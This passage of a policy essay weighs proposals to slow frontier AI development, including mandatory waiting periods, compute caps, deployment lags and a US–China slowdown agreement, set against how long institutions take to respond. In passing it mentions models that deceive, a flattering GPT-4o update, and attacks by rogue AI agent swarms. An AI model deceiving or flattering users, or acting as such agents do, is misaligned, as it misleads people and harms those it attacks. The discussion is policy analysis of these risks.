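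The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has estimated the total effect with a computer model of this feedback loop. In the model, AI takes over the coding in AI research, then the rest of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
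|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland reports an estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can set one company back against its competitors and still hardly slow the whole field.

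These estimates favour the longer wait because Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

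One assumption can change the forecast by far more than any of these delays. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), presents a similar model that accounts for research that is hard to check. In this model, AI's ability to judge whether a promising result has real value improves only a sixth as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. This moves the automation of nearly all expert work from June 2027 to February 2029. The waiting periods would probably gain less time in this slower scenario, because each new model would speed up research less, but society would have twenty more months anyway. They would gain more time if progress were faster, so they are a kind of insurance against fast progress.

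The 14-day wait has disappointed people who want a slowdown. Amodei's first essay reminded the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström of a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 rather than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capabilities are still six generations away, so six waits would add only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

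### Caps on computing power and Plan A

Larger delays need stronger measures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check these disclosures, and that the share used for capabilities research be capped. They estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI research, by about a year. They don't expect one year to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

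Such a cap could also let people learn from using AI, because they would get more experience with each generation of models and more time before the next. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, a company cuts the share for capability research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 per cent. It could then handle more than two and a half times as much customer use with the same chips.

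*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, includes an option to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A fixed cap on computing power adds most of its time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a nine-month lag slows progress more at high levels of capability. The group would prefer to slow down late, when the risk is greater and better AI systems can help with safety research. A legislature already working on a bill gains as much from an early month as from a late one, but an early month helps little if nobody starts on the bill until the danger is obvious. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would combine them with lags if politics allowed.

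If America slowed down alone, China might catch up, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take about a year. Under an international agreement, unused computing power could accumulate and make AI progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

The group's main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is therefore a verified slowdown agreed between America and China. Axios' *First look* reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of one year, which would divide *g* by about ten in the formula for the window. Companies would have to be open about everything except the models' parameters, so that outsiders could check their work. Of the proposals here, Plan A would provide by far the most time, but it is the least likely to happen soon. The group acknowledges the gridlock in Congress and the tension with China, and says it would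 still rather recommend what it thinks is right.

An economic model suggests that extra safety research may matter more than slower progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

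This counts against the idea that slowing down is valuable in itself. But the regulator in Gan's model limits how long anyone can delay a capability, which rules out a slowdown as long as Plan A's. Safety knowledge in the model comes from research that uses a laboratory's computing power, and a parliament or a school can't learn faster by using more computing power. Taking computing power from customers would also leave the public with less experience of AI.

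### What would fit into each delay

The steps by which society has learned from AI and other technologies give a sense of how much each delay is worth.

| Delay | Would be long enough for | Would be too short for |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (training delay) | OpenAI to begin withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o (3 days) | An incident report under California's law (15 days) |
| 2–4 weeks (14-day wait) | That incident report | METR's work at Anthropic (11 weeks) |
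| 2–5 months (60-to-90-day wait) | METR's work at Anthropic | California's law on companion chatbots (14 months) |
| About a year (15 per cent cap) | Researchers to raise the number of causal studies of AI in schools from 20 to 52 (8 months) | The same chatbot law |
| About a decade (Plan A) | The slowest part of the EU's AI Act (87 months) | A sound study of Facebook's effect on students (16 years) |

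By this comparison, Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay would give a company enough time to fix a product and perhaps report an incident. The longer wait would allow a serious outside investigation. None of the American proposals would give legislators enough time to pass even a modest law from start to finish.

However, a delay adds to the time people already have, so it can help even if it is too short to pass a whole law in. Suppose that a law is equally likely to take effect at any moment from a year before the window closes to a year after. It then has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. A delay of two or three days would raise this by about a third of a percentage point. Two weeks would raise it to 52 per cent, two months to 58, five months to 71 and a full year to 100. The eight-point gain from a two-month delay would be worthwhile if the rule stopped neither research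 nor sales, though it falls well short of what Amodei hoped for.

The public learned of the first attack by a swarm of AI agents in July 2026, and Amodei thought a catastrophic one might be possible between about March and September 2027, 8 to 14 months later. A California law written in response to the first attack would normally take effect in January 2028, about three and a half to nine and a half months too late. If the longer wait delayed dangerous swarms by two to five months, the law could take effect in time only in the more favourable cases. A one-year delay would be enough in all of them.

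But a mandatory wait would need a new law, unless the government could impose it under existing powers. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down now with almost no preparation. If Congress took as long with Amodei's proposal as New York did with its AI law, the wait would begin in autumn 2028, more than a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Only voluntary measures and emergency orders are likely to begin as early as Lifland's calculation assumes.

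### Whether people would waste the time

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He says that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this argument as a common objection to slowing down, which is that safety research is probably best done just before the risky systems arrive.

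The formula partly supports him. The first visible harm from rogue agents came after 2023, so the pause would have postponed the attack on Hugging Face by up to six months but would not have lengthened the window after it. Sexual deepfakes had been visible since 2017, but Congress had already let more than five years pass, so another six months would probably have made little difference.

Amodei's argument is about laboratory research, but legislators didn't need a more capable model to begin their work. California's SB 1047, proposed in February 2024, covered most of the dangers he now wants a law to address. After a six-month pause, laws and technical standards already on their own timetables would have taken effect while models were up to half a year less advanced. Schools could have written their rules before the homework tools improved again, but they might not have done so, since most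 American schools still had no guidance on AI in 2023–24. The pause could have helped some institutions, but it would have done little for the many that had not yet started.

A related view is that people act because they feel urgency, and that extra time only lets them put things off. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) subtitles Erdil's discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause now would freeze AI at a level that has not yet alarmed most governments into acting, and it might end before they agreed on anything.

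History offers some support for this. America, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s. They signed a partial one in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Years of talks had not been enough without the crisis, but they help explain how the three countries could agree so quickly after it. The American drug laws passed quickly for similar reasons.

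People therefore need urgency to start adapting and then enough time to finish. Slower growth is better for this than an early pause, because new models would keep providing evidence of what AI can do. It would help less with people who react only to a sudden shock.

A government that waited until everyone was convinced of the urgency could also act too late. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert at about 20 per cent, which is already a substantial risk, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. The AI Futures Project also warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a chosen threshold, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

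Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion to Erdil. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. His plan doesn't require convincing people before the pause, but someone would have to use the time it buys, and the talks would have to move much faster than most.

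### Who would set the pace

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Noahpinion, an economics blog, reads the letter as resting on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the ability to slow down is a good way to reduce the danger. None of these claims is about giving society time to learn. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by someone who would have signed the letter, argues more directly that people need a chance to adapt and that rapid change will strain fragile social institutions.

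In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objects to letting an AI company's chief executive design the slowdown. He grants that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them may also hope for a job at the company they are judging.

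METR's assessment gave outsiders a deeply informed estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which they would not otherwise have had. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be genuine, but the public still has to take much of the case on trust, which makes it harder for others to accept the cause of a danger and act on it.

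Amodei's second essay answers part of Karpf's criticism by calling for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei also argues that states should still be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with a law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's safety practices are anywhere near adequate, but strongly agrees with Amodei on both state rules and lawsuits. These points matter here because lawsuits and state laws have so far produced some of the quickest responses to AI harms.

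Some people who want rapid progress also favour pacing. The subtitle of Rao (2026), *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow America only slightly overall, or not at all. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that if AI advances faster than the institutions around it, frightened politicians may take control of the industry, and that a moderate slowdown could prevent this. Such a slowdown could also replace some detailed safety rules, because it gives defenders time to respond for themselves. This seems plausible, though a company that expects to profit before any crackdown has less reason to care.

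Leicht's main complaint is that hardly anyone has worked out what pacing means in practice. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards developers must meet before going further, and direct limits on how much progress they can make at a time. He would prepare all three and use them in sequence. Each has practical problems. For example, companies could get around input limits fairly easily, and a regulator relying on quarterly reports could miss a great deal between reports. He expects governments to try to slow AI at some point anyway, and fears that without preparation they would simply shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

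Some of that preparation could start before any slowdown. Larsen and Dean want companies to start recording and disclosing now how they use their computing power, because legislators could write a law faster around a system that companies had already tested. If this made it possible to pass and enforce a cap six months sooner, it would gain more time for that one law than Lifland expects from the 60-to-90-day wait, without slowing AI.
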